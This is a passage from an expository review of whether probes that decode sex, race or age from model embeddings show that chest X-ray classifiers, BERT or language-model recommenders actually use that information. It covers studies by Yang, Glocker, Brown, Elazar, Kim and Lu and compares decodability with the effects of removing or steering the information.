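Medical imaging provides more evidence, though much of it concerns race or age. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models to detect conditions in chest X-rays for *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, which later appeared as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They froze each model's vectors, trained a logistic regression to predict patients' demographics from them, and compared its AUC with the gap between groups in how often the model missed illness.

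Models with higher embedding AUCs, meaning that their vectors revealed more about patients, tended to have larger gaps. In the five examples the researchers highlight, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. The lowest came from models that detected a collapsed lung, and was the only one for sex alone. Models with low embedding AUCs also did well on data from other hospitals. On average, choosing the model with the lowest embedding AUC gave smaller gaps at those hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data.

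This is good evidence that decodability can help researchers choose between models trained for the same task, but weaker evidence that the demographic information causes the gaps. A training setting that changes the AUC may also affect the errors through some other mechanism, and Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode demographics without using them.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested whether a successful probe shows that a diagnostic model uses sex or race. They trained one model only on X-rays of men, so it could not learn a link between sex and disease. A probe could still predict sex from its vectors with an AUC above 0.90, as could a probe on vectors from a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Probes for race reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75 even on vectors from a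 network with random weights.

X-rays of men and women look different, and a network that preserves enough of the image will preserve some of that difference. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information it encodes. In further tests, they found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, though they warn that their methods could miss weak effects. Some gaps between racial groups also disappeared when they balanced the test data by race, age and disease, so part of the apparent bias came from the makeup of the test data.

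Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, went further by varying how much age information a model encoded. They trained each model to both detect disease and predict age, and varied whether training rewarded or penalised the age prediction. This gave 125 models for each dataset. If unfairness rises and falls with the amount of age information, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

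The researchers compared models whose vectors predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. When patients with and without fluid around the lungs had similar ages in the training data, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age. When the researchers made the patients with fluid about 11 years older on average, the difference was 47%. The age probe could not have predicted this change, because its results were about the same in both cases.

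In the age-skewed data, models that encoded age more strongly were clearly less fair (absolute rank correlation 0.67), but there was no significant relationship in the balanced data. This helps reconcile the findings of Yang and colleagues with those of Glocker and colleagues. Decodability can track bias among models trained on the same data for the same task, particularly if the attribute is linked to the correct answer in that data. A single AUC from an unfamiliar model is much weaker evidence of how it behaves.

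Unfairness can also have other causes. Brown and colleagues found that a skin-condition model strongly encoded age and was much worse at detecting acne in older patients, but changing how much age information it encoded had no systematic effect on the gap.

### Removing the information and watching the output

Another way to test whether a trained system uses information is to remove that information from its vectors and see whether its outputs change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with grammatical information in BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used the method from *Null It Out* to remove directions one at a time until a linear probe could predict a property, such as part of speech, no better than guessing. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's original output layer, which predicts words.

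Removing any part of a vector can damage a system, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. These are four of their six results:

| property | probe accuracy | accuracy from guessing the commonest label | word prediction after removal | word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
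| named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of damage, while removing random directions did little, so BERT's output layer probably relied on part of speech. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive.

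Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to estimate that correlation well, but the phrase example alone shows that decodable information can be irrelevant to an output.

To assess gender bias, the analyst should measure the gap in outcomes between men and women rather than accuracy. Suppose a recruitment system passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, but passes 50 of each after gender is removed. Its accuracy could be the same before and after, even though it had clearly been using gender.

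Removing gender may also remove related information, such as experience in nursing, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the system used gender itself. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the removed labels back to the system and retraining its later layers. If performance doesn't recover, the procedure must have removed something else. Linear removal can also leave gender in a form that a nonlinear system can still use, so the system may rely on gender even if its output doesn't change.

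Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied linear removal to 24 patient characteristics, including sex. They used about 230,000 X-rays and six image models, and measured how much removing each characteristic lowered the AUC for detecting ten findings, such as a collapsed lung:

| characteristic | AUC for predicting it | average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
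|---|---|---|
| sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict and among the least useful for diagnosis. The strength of each characteristic's association with the finding in the patient data was a better guide, accounting for about half of the variation in these falls. Adding the probe's AUC explained less than one additional percentage point. An analyst using a gender probe should therefore also check how strongly gender is related to the labels used to train the system.

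Unlike Elazar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues retrained the diagnostic classifier after each removal. A retrained classifier can switch to other clues, so this tests whether diagnosis needs the removed information, not whether the original classifier used it. The removal was also far from complete, since a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered vectors with an AUC of 0.97. A separate test with nonlinear removal gave the same ranking for five of the characteristics, and sex and race were again the least useful. This makes the main result more convincing.

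Removing race reduced the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. They also examined CheXzero. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had reported that such a model revealed more about patients' demographics than radiologists could see in the same X-rays. In the new tests, CheXzero had a racial gap of 0.059, but removing race lowered its diagnostic AUC by only 0.0013. Large gaps can therefore exist even when linear information about race contributes little to diagnosis.

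### Hidden states and recommendations in language models

Recommenders built on language models allow a more direct comparison, because the analyst can change one word about the user and see how both the hidden states and the recommendations change. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fair on the Surface?* for books, films and games, using six families of open-weight models. Each pair of prompts contained the same history of likes and differed only in the user's stated gender, age or race, as in "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man".

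They measured the internal change as the cosine distance between the two sets of hidden states, giving more weight to layers from which a probe could predict the attribute well. For the output, they compared the two top-ten lists with a measure that counts shared titles and gives more weight to higher-ranked titles. A score of 0 means identical lists, and 1 means no overlap.

The size of the shift in a user's hidden states only weakly predicted how much their recommendations changed, with a rank correlation rarely above 0.22. Some users received similar lists despite large internal shifts, and others received very different lists after small ones.

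This does not test AUC itself. The prompts state the user's gender outright, so a probe's AUC would probably be close to 1 in every model. Noise may also explain part of the weak correlation. Most of the average output changes were between 0.40 and 0.98, and language models can reorder a list after almost any change in wording. Comparing these changes with the effect of an irrelevant edit, such as "The user is left-handed", would show how much of the change is specific to gender.

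Lu and colleagues also tried to reduce the internal differences with activation steering, which adjusts a model's hidden states while it runs. Steering made the internal shift up to eight times smaller, but the recommendations for the two versions of the user became more different in every condition they tested. This may be because steering disturbed the models in ways unrelated to gender, which a comparison with random adjustments could test. An analyst who measured only the hidden states would have reported an improvement even though the recommendations got worse.
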